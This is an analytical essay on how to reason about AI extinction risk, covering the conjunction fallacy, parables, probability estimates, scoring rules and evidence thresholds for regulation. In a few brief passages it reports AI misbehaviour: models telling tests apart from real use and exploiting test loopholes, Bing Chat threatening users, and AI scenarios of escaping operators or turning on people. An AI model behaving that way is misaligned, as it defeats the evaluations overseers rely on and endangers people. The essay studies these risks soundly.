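In 2015 Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, explained in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* why he did nothing to prevent AI from turning evil. He compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, which might be serious hundreds of years from now, if people have colonised the planet by then, but which nobody could usefully work on yet. In a shorter version, in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he adds, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" His rule is to leave a problem alone while it is too distant for anyone to make progress on.

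Ng allowed that some AI system might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. When Cegłowski made a similar point in his talk, MIRI replied that people lose very little by starting early if the problem proves easy, but a lot by starting late if it proves hard.

The comparison was more reasonable in 2015 than it is now. Ng illustrated how far off human-level AI was by saying that translation systems had been trained on more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated far worse than people. That example is long out of date. Researchers can also now study misbehavior in plenty of capable agents. In September 2026, several warnings came from inside AI companies. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes the researcher Jacob Coxon resigning from Anthropic and accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with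 our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. They may be wrong, as Franzen thinks, but it is hard to argue that the technology they are worried about is as remote as a planet nobody has reached.

Ng has not changed his mind. According to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, he said that month that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation. In 2023 he had estimated that AI had about a one in 10 million chance of wiping out humanity in the next hundred years. The Mars story can't support that figure, because a person can think a problem is too distant to work on and still expect it to arrive. Ng needs a separate argument that the risk over those hundred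 years is that low.

### Why detail persuades

A vivid story can make a claim seem more probable while making it less so. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, begin with perhaps the simplest law of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% of respondents chose the second, according to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011). But if 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 can be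 feminist bank tellers.

Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. About 65% of the students chose the longer sequence, although it can't turn up unless the shorter one does. The extra green probably made it look more typical of a mostly green die. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that loose use of the word "probable" can't explain this result, because the students only had to try to win the money.

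Experts made the same mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The estimates averaged about 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the first to mean a suspension without an invasion.

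Some of this difference may have been sensible. The mention of Poland might have reminded analysts of a way for relations to break down that the other group had overlooked. A scenario can show a reader that an outcome is more probable than she thought, but she should never conclude that the scenario is more probable than the outcome. The same law applies to the dragon's owner. A floating, heatless dragon without a body can't be more probable than a dragon of some kind, so each excuse makes his claim harder to believe.

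### The argument over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research, become superintelligent and, in the darker of two endings, wipe out humanity. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, complains that the story persuades through the techniques of a thriller rather than through forecasting, and says it reminds him of the Linda problem. He finds no real account of how anyone would build the story's five increasingly powerful systems.

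Marcus then supposes that the story needs eight unlikely developments, each with an independent 5% chance, which makes the chance of all eight about 4 in 100 billion. Multiplying this way is misleading because AI that speeds up research would make several of the later developments more likely. If each had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the total would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%. The Linda problem also weakens Marcus's argument. Linda may well be a bank teller even if she is unlikely to be a feminist one, and similarly a catastrophe could happen in some other way, or a few years later, even if this exact story is nearly impossible.

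Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the detail by saying that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. They say they are depicting one of many possible futures. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Alexander's hope for something concrete enough that readers would call it totally wrong and write their own version, and Lunt does both.

Writing a scenario can also expose assumptions that an abstract proposal hides. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives an example from the group's next project. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, but realised while writing that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement didn't exist, so they went back and added a crash programme to develop it. They also admit that people rate easily imagined events as more likely, so writing a scenario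 can make its writers overconfident.

Concrete predictions are also easier to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026. OpenAI's annual revenue reached roughly $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Marcus had thought that agents like the first in the story would probably remain demonstrations for years, but by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was earning money at a rate of over $500 million a year. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the early chapters could be quite accurate without being much evidence for the later ones, in which the machines turn on people.

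Writing several stories probably keeps most of the benefit and reduces the risk that one of them dominates readers' thinking. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British government's science office (GO-Science) combined six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. It expects the real future to contain elements of each.

### What a thought experiment can prove

The philosopher John Norton holds that a thought experiment is an argument in disguise. A standard example is Galileo's argument against the idea that heavier bodies fall faster. If they did, tying a light stone to a heavy one should slow the heavy one down. But the two stones together weigh more than the heavy one alone, so they should also fall faster. Both can't be true, so something in the idea must be wrong. The same argument works without picturing any stones. For Norton, a thought experiment can show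 that a set of beliefs is inconsistent or that a rule has an exception, but it can't establish a fact about the world that its premises don't support. He also notes that people can often construct equally vivid thought experiments with opposite conclusions, so vividness is a poor guide to which one is right.

Daniel Dennett called many philosophical thought experiments "intuition pumps", because they are designed to produce a strong intuition and may not contain a proper argument. He first used the phrase about John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Dennett thought people agreed with Searle largely because they pictured something far simpler than any program that could hold such a conversation. He recommended changing each detail of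 a thought experiment to see whether it still produces the same intuition.

Norton would therefore remove the details of a story, and Dennett would vary them. Dennett's method is helpful when a reader has supplied an important premise without noticing, since she can hardly write down a premise she doesn't know she is using. Together with MIRI's clowns, the two philosophers suggest four tests:

1. Write the parable as premises and a conclusion.
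2. Ask whether it builds in the fact that people dispute.
3. Change one detail and see whether the verdict survives.
4. Apply the same inference to a case where the parable's author would reject the result.

### Testing the strangers in robes

Cegłowski's parable implies that a strange claim is probably false if the people making it behave like a cult, because such groups are nearly always wrong and an easily persuaded listener learns little from failing to refute them. This is a respectable argument as long as the conclusion keeps the word "probably".

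The parable assumes its first premise, that people who worry about AI resemble a cult, by giving the strangers robes. That resemblance is one of the things in dispute. Cegłowski points to their promises of immortality, their sense of urgency and their need for money. MIRI answers that they look pretty good on the surface, and lists well-known researchers such as Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton.

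If the strangers in robes said instead that they could smell gas coming from the house, almost anyone would check, however creepily they said it. So the original verdict depends less on the robes than on how improbable a UFO visit already seemed and what people would have to give up to prepare for one. People disagree about the corresponding questions for AI, and how strange the people giving the warning seem doesn't help to answer them.

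Cegłowski provides an example for the fourth test. He opens his talk with the physicists who wondered, before the first atomic test in 1945, whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and he calls this a legitimate concern. Yet an outsider judging them by appearances would have had reason to avoid them. They lived in a closed compound in New Mexico, some used false names, and they thought a few kilograms of metal could destroy a city. Cegłowski could reply that they understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate the risk, and that nobody understands minds that well. That may be a good reply, but it depends on the merits of the argument, which his rule was supposed to let a listener ignore.

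### Testing the alchemists

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a parable from the other side. As *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* retells it, a king threatens to execute any alchemist who fails to turn lead into gold, along with the alchemist's entire village. Many alchemists try anyway. The gold stands for AI that does what people want, and the king for AI that kills everyone.

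The premises are roughly that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, that a single failure would kill everyone, and that nobody has the right to take that chance with other people's lives. The conclusion is that nobody should try to build one. Writing out the premises and conclusion is useful because the story is easy to misread. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* describes an initial reading in which the gold was superintelligence itself and the king's threat was bankruptcy, which would make the story about companies attempting the impossible. Cegłowski also uses alchemists, but to argue that people understand the mind too poorly to worry about superintelligence yet.

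The story assumes two disputed claims. Readers know that alchemists couldn't make gold, and they are told that the king allows no second attempt. Yudkowsky's critics doubt that safety is as far beyond present methods as gold was beyond alchemy, and that the first serious failure would be the last.

Changing the details shows which of these matters more. Suppose the alchemists succeed nine times out of ten. Most villagers would still object to a neighbour who took a 10% chance with all their lives, so the verdict stays the same. If the king instead only fined an alchemist for each of the first hundred failures, trying would seem quite reasonable, even if success was unlikely. The parable therefore depends more on the penalty for failure than on the odds of success, and a critic should concentrate on whether people could survive and learn from early failures.

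For the last test, suppose a comet is about to hit the Earth, nobody knows how to deflect it, and everyone will die if the attempt fails. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably want engineers to try. But the comet is coming whatever the engineers do, whereas the king threatens only villages whose alchemists make an attempt. The parable therefore needs the further premise that people can stay safe by not trying. Cowen, for one, rejects that premise because he doesn't expect countries to stop together.

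## Whether an unprecedented event can be given a probability

The villagers in the alchemist story can object to a neighbour's 10% chance of killing them all because the story gives the number. For a real technology, someone has to estimate it, and people disagree about whether anyone can do that for an event that has never happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can have probabilities. But they think a forecaster has only three ways to convince someone who doubts her estimate, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

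### Three ways to justify a number

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the accidents of similar drivers. The insurer has to decide which drivers are similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing similar cases is harder in politics. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have grouped that event with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can learn nothing from these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That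 is a bit too strong, since the industrial revolution is some guide to how fast economies change. But they are right that we can't get a probability of extinction from past cases. Alexander's two reference classes, which give 1% and 93%, also suggest this.

A forecaster can instead deduce a probability from a model that both sides trust. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works for one extinction risk, an asteroid impact, with some help from past cases. People have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. In a simplified example, if impacts with ten times the energy are always ten times as rare, and impacts of a certain size happen once a year, then an impact a million times as energetic should happen about once in a million years, although nobody has seen one. Researchers can use data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions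 from physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

The probability of a large asteroid impact can be estimated because large rocks obey the same physics as small ones. The future of AI depends on inventions and on what companies and governments do, and nobody has a comparable law for those. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI. Carlsmith helpfully divides the problem into six steps, but he still had to judge the probability of each one himself.

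That leaves personal judgement, in the form of a subjective probability, which states someone's degree of belief as a number. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers for AI "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that the estimates differ by orders of magnitude, even among people who spent months in a forecasting tournament trying to persuade each other. One person's estimate can also be unstable. *My P(doom) is 2.76%* bases the figure in its title on 11 separate claims. The same forecaster's sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, gives a figure about six times as high. The forecaster says that most of the increase came from a change of method rather than from new evidence, which suggests that the decimal places mean very little.

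People can reasonably trust an unexplained judgement from someone who has often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor see three obstacles to relying on a track record in this way for extinction by AI. First, skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to such a different event. Second, if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. The third obstacle is mathematical and applies to any very rare event.

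### How scores treat rare events

Forecasters' records usually rely on one of two scores. Write p for the probability that the forecaster gave, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = ln(probability given to what actually happened)

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% probability gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, where lower is better. Her logarithmic score is −0.22 if it happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, where closer to zero is better. Both scores reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If she believes 30% and says so, she can expect a Brier score of 0.21. If she says 10% or 50%, she can expect 0.25.

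Neither score heavily penalizes exaggerating small risks. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million adds only about 0.0001 to their Brier score on average. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A forecaster who is slightly better at everyday questions can therefore have the best record in the field while overstating rare dangers by a factor of 10,000.

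Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of F scoring better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

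So many questions are needed because G goes wrong on only 1% of them, and only slightly each time. If ε is G's minimum of 1%, F's average advantage per question is roughly ε²/4 (about 0.000025) under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 (about 0.0000003) under the Brier score. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by a few tenths. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score (a hundred million when ε is 1%) and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score (a trillion).

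Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration from a forecaster's record. But their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, chance affects their results almost equally, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. An evaluator could do even better by looking only at the questions on which G says 1%. If the true chances are closer to one in a million, about 300 such questions would probably reveal G's exaggeration, because about three of the events should happen if 1% is right, and there is only a 5% chance that none will.

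The argument about rare events is therefore weaker than it looks, although testing forecasts of them is still difficult in practice. A test needs hundreds of very unlikely events whose outcomes will soon be known, and distinguishing a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million would take about 30,000. The better objection seems to be that forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another. A forecaster who exaggerates the risk of a bank collapse, for example, may not exaggerate the risk from AI.

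Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity. But a forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million gets the best average score by saying about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the middle of her range may be closer to what people mean by her true belief. For deciding on a precaution, however, 0.5% is the right figure, because it is the overall chance she gives the disaster of happening.

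### What people decide when they won't give a number

A probability is partly a more exact way of saying how likely something is. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) points out that "very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then. A space agency would also plan differently for a mission with a 5% chance of success than for one with a 25% chance, though both are unlikely to succeed.

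Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers make this subject clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is about a thousand times too high for the label. The example also supports using numbers, since without hers nobody would have known how likely she thought doom was.

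People who refuse to give a number still have to choose a policy. By the simple C/L test, a government that rejects a precaution costing 1% as much as the disaster is in effect judging the chance of disaster to be below 1%, even if its ministers never think about that figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense for a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Where such policies exist, they can be justified without settling on a probability. Better computer security in hospitals, for instance, is worth having just to protect against ordinary criminals. But some expensive precautions make sense only if the risk is large, and rejecting them also requires a judgement about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asks how they can be confident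 of this if forecasts are so unreliable, and why policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high.

If none of the three ways can justify an estimate of 10%, none can justify Ng's estimate of one in 10 million either. According to the essay, only people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates. That may be a good rule for governments, but it assigns the burden of proof and gives no reason to think the risk is small.

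Stating numbers also lets other people check them for consistency. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand if AI helped someone shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of coming to believe one in a thousand already implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated figure. Nobody could have noticed this if the sceptic had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would be worrying.

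Other people can also follow how a numerical forecast changes over time. On Metaculus, a forecasting website where Hickman worked when she wrote the essay, users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. During the same weeks, one headline said that Russia probably wouldn't attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and another headline ruled it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they never doubted forecasts of this kind, which are settled within months.

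Narayanan and Kapoor would like more short-term forecasts about AI itself, because these can show who understands the technology. The event being forecast still has to be well defined. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but for this question, matching human intelligence meant doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant very little for policy.

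A second commenter under their essay raises a problem that scoring can't solve. The chance of an asteroid impact can be estimated on the assumption that people do nothing, but AI poses no risk unless people build it. Someone who says 1% may be assuming that companies will work hard on safety, and a reader may then conclude that they needn't bother. The commenter concludes that the whole approach is useless. That seems too pessimistic, because a forecaster can give a separate probability for each policy under discussion, although a single figure with no stated policy is easy to misread.

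### The principle of indifference

Alexander's rule is to start at 50% when completely ignorant, and he applies it to AI in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. The rule follows from the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no known reason to favour one of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 and warned that it could lead to contradictions.

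Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, explains Keynes's simplest example. You haven't seen a certain book and have no idea what colour it is. It is either red or not red, so the principle of indifference gives red 50%. The same reasoning gives black and blue 50% each, and the three add up to 150%, which is impossible. Humanity can die out only once, so the same problem arises if someone who knows nothing gives 50% each to extinction by AI, by a pandemic and by nuclear war.

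One suggested fix is to divide the possibilities as finely as one can and treat only the smallest ones as equally probable. This works for a die, which has six faces however anyone describes it. But it fails for possible futures, which, like colours, shade into each other without any smallest division.

Two equally obvious scales can give different probabilities for the same event. Suppose all you know about a technology is that it will arrive between 10 and 50 years from now. If every year is equally likely, there is a 25% chance that it will arrive within 20 years. But you could describe the same ignorance by saying that engineers will finish between 2% and 10% of the work each year. To finish within 20 years, they need to complete at least 5% a year, and if every speed is equally likely, the chance is about 63%. Norton makes the same point with light, which you can describe equally well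 by its wavelength or its frequency.

This objection weakens Alexander's claim less than one might expect, because he adds that nobody has zero knowledge. People know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. His 50% applies only to someone without such knowledge. Still, the principle can't supply a starting probability to adjust in light of that knowledge, and for extinction by AI the starting point greatly affects the answer.

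Norton concludes that probability is the wrong way to represent complete ignorance. If nothing favours one possibility over another, a reasonable person should treat them alike, but needn't give them probabilities that add up to 100%.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Alexander gives the example of a coin known to be fair and a coin biased in an unknown direction. Heads gets 50% in both cases. He sees no harm in this, because anyone who wants to know how good the evidence is can ask. Lohn, whose brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology appeared in May 2026, thinks policymakers should ask every time, and offers a way to record the answer.

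He separates randomness from ignorance. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Which side comes up is random, but you are also ignorant of what is on the other three. There are then three reasonable answers to questions about rolling a star:

- **Belief** is how far the evidence supports a star. Only one side definitely has one, so belief is 1/6.
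- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank, so plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability** is 1/3 if you assume that the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen.

If you saw all six sides, the three answers would be the same.

Belief differs from probability in that doubting a claim doesn't count as evidence against it. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That gives 80% belief that he is guilty, but no belief at all that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. Lohn therefore records an opinion about a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1, namely how certain the expert is that it will happen (C), how certain she is that it won't (N), and how much she doesn't know (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as:

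p = C / (C + N)

Two experts can now give the same probability and mean very different things by it:

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert thinks she knows everything relevant, and that a catastrophe has a one in four chance, like drawing a heart from a pack of cards. A policymaker who trusts her has no reason to pay for more research into how likely it is, and should decide now how much prevention that risk justifies. The second expert gives the same odds based on the little evidence she has, but a modest discovery could change her mind completely. A policymaker who trusts her should probably pay for more research before doing anything expensive that can't be undone.

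Lohn also shows that people can agree about the evidence for danger but disagree about the probability. An expert at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, and one at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. They have the same belief in a catastrophe but differ about how strong the case for safety is, so they would make more progress by discussing safety than by going over the danger again. To find such cases, he wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

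### Where the method runs into trouble

Belief and plausibility are no easier to justify than a single probability. Lohn admits that they are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had less practice at estimating them. He thinks they are worth having mainly because they help people say what they mean.

His formula for probability is also questionable when ignorance is large. Someone with a scrap of evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, say [0.001, 0, 0.999], gets a probability of 100%. Dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety, as the principle of indifference recommends, would give about 50%, and would also raise the second expert's probability in the table from 25% to 50%. Belief and plausibility let people report their ignorance without turning it into a probability, but anyone who wants a single figure still has to choose how to divide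 that ignorance.

Combining experts is harder still. Suppose two of them say 15% and 20%, and an analyst reads these as [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine independent opinions, the analyst multiplies them. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert points to catastrophe and the other to safety. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so that belief in a catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4%. If the analyst instead reads the experts as ignorant about everything they didn't assign to catastrophe, the results are very different:

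| How the analyst reads the 15% and 20% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of safety | Dempster | 4% | 4% |
| The rest is certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

Two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% can support a belief of 3% or 32%, depending on what the experts meant, which is a good reason to ask them. A figure below both estimates makes sense if each expert has separate evidence of safety. If both have merely read the same articles, multiplying counts that evidence twice. In that case, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging, which gives a result between the two estimates.

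Dempster's rule can also give very bad results when experts conflict. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each assigns the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so it becomes certain under the rule. Yager's rule would give a result of almost total ignorance, which is much more sensible. Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can produce strange and varied results, and that none is always best.

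### Deciding from an interval

Philosophers and statisticians have a related method called imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that it represents one person's opinion by a set of probabilities, like a committee whose members each have their own number. Every member gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, but their numbers for a coin of unknown bias can cover everything from 0 to 100%. Each member follows the ordinary rules of probability and updates on new evidence in the usual way. Lohn's measures are less closely tied to those rules, and he warns that belief and plausibility may not be lower and upper limits on a probability when experts conflict.

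If the probabilities held by a committee's members cover the whole range from 0 to 100%, they will still cover it after any amount of ordinary evidence, because some members will have started so close to 0 or 100% that the evidence barely moves them. If the members instead start between 1% and 99%, a result with a likelihood ratio of 100 moves them to between 50% and 99.99%. That range is far more useful, but someone has to justify leaving out the extremes.

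People who prefer single numbers reply that how easily an estimate changes shows how much evidence is behind it. Under Laplace's rule, someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses should raise their probability of heads on the next toss only from 50% to 50.5% after seeing one more head, while someone who had never seen the coin tossed should go from 50% to 67%. A policymaker could therefore learn much of what Lohn wants to know by asking each expert which findings would change their estimate, and by how much.

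The hardest part of the decision is still choosing which end of the interval to act on. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. For Lohn's second expert, belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%, so a government that goes by belief would refuse and one that goes by plausibility would act. A government that always went by belief would ignore every danger that nobody had studied, while one that always went by plausibility would take precautions against almost anything that nobody had ruled out. Lohn expects that high ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so encourage more aggressive policies. A sceptic could fairly object that a lack of evidence would then strengthen the case for precaution.

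Requiring an option to look good across the whole interval also causes trouble. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each might be a terrible bet on its own, so a cautious person may refuse both, although taking both guarantees a profit of 5. Some decision rules avoid this mistake, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the best-known fix leads to strange choices in other cases. Seamus Bradley, who favours imprecise probabilities and has applied them to climate decisions, calls his conclusions "largely negative", because decisions under severe uncertainty are bound to be difficult.

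## How much evidence a government should need before it acts

A government that can't put a firm number on a danger still has to decide whether to act now or wait for better evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this choice the "evidence dilemma". They warn that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", and that "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". The report doesn't recommend particular policies.

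A rule for AI could go out of date as the technology changes. For example, many proposed laws single out powerful AI models by how much computing power went into training them. But Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly improve through techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A law that counted only the computing power used in the initial training would miss more and more of what makes a model powerful.

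Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence either. The same report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. Evidence of safety may therefore become less reliable as models become more capable.

### The case for a high bar

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors proposed that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, quotes their article to criticise it. The proposal resembles the conservative rules of science, but it applies only to policies that commit a government heavily. A request for information probably wouldn't count, but a ban on a kind of model presumably would, because companies would reorganise around it and some would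 then lobby to keep it.

The best-known decision of this kind is Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), the bill would have required the largest developers to accept outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" to shut down their models, and would have clarified their legal liability for harm. Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of intervening in a state bill. Zoe Lofgren and others wrote in a letter that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

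Newsom had other reasons for the veto besides the lack of evidence. He feared that the bill would hold back useful innovation, and he objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". So he wanted more evidence than existed in 2024, but not as much as a catastrophe would provide, and he didn't say how much would be enough.

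Martin Casado, of Andreessen's firm a16z, would keep the existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what computers already make possible. Suppose that 10 in every million people who try to make a dangerous pathogen would succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 12 would succeed with a chatbot's help. The marginal risk is 2 in a million, and that is the right figure for deciding whether to regulate the chatbot, because attributing all 12 to it would exaggerate its effect sixfold.

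Marginal risk is a good way to think about misuse, and California later wrote something like it into law. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes from "catastrophic risk" any danger from information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form. But as a reason to wait, the argument has two weaknesses. First, marginal risk can change with every new model. Casado was writing in December 2024, and during 2025 several companies' tests couldn't rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Second, comparing AI with existing software does little to reduce the estimated risk of losing control of an AI system. Ordinary software doesn't make plans to escape its operators, so nearly all of that risk is marginal.

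Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good whatever the risk turns out to be. A duty to report serious incidents is one such policy, because a government would want to know about AI-assisted fraud even if no AI system ever threatened humanity. But this approach protects people from false alarms much better than from missed dangers, since it excludes any precaution that is justified only when the risk is large.

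### What the existing evidence leaves out

Casper and colleagues think that requiring strong evidence leads governments to unfairly neglect some risks, because the evidence that reaches policymakers is skewed. They point first to selective disclosure. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, although other developers could have learned from one. Lawyers also commonly warn companies against writing down dangers, since a plaintiff may later show the document to a jury.

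Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly check whether a language model makes openly hostile statements about a group, and train it to stop. The same model may still associate the group with worse jobs or lower intelligence, which is harder to detect. One review of benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness found that many mostly reflected a model's general capability.

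Finally, the companies that regulation would affect pay for and carry out much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

These are real biases, but they don't show that the danger is greater than the evidence suggests. Some biases work the other way. Researchers who look for alarming behaviour publish the most alarming examples they find, and foundations that worry about AI pay for much of the work on its risks. The biases are a better reason to collect evidence that companies would not volunteer than to assume the worst about what is missing.

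Casper and colleagues also use the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 to argue that a good safety record can be misleading. They count only Challenger's own nine successful launches before the disaster. The whole shuttle fleet had flown 24 times without losing a crew.

Even 24 successful flights in a row were weak evidence that the space shuttle was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers tended to put it at about 1 in 100. A run of 24 successes would happen about 79% of the time if the engineers were right, and almost every time if the managers were. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, so the flights gave little basis for telling a very safe vehicle from a rather dangerous one.

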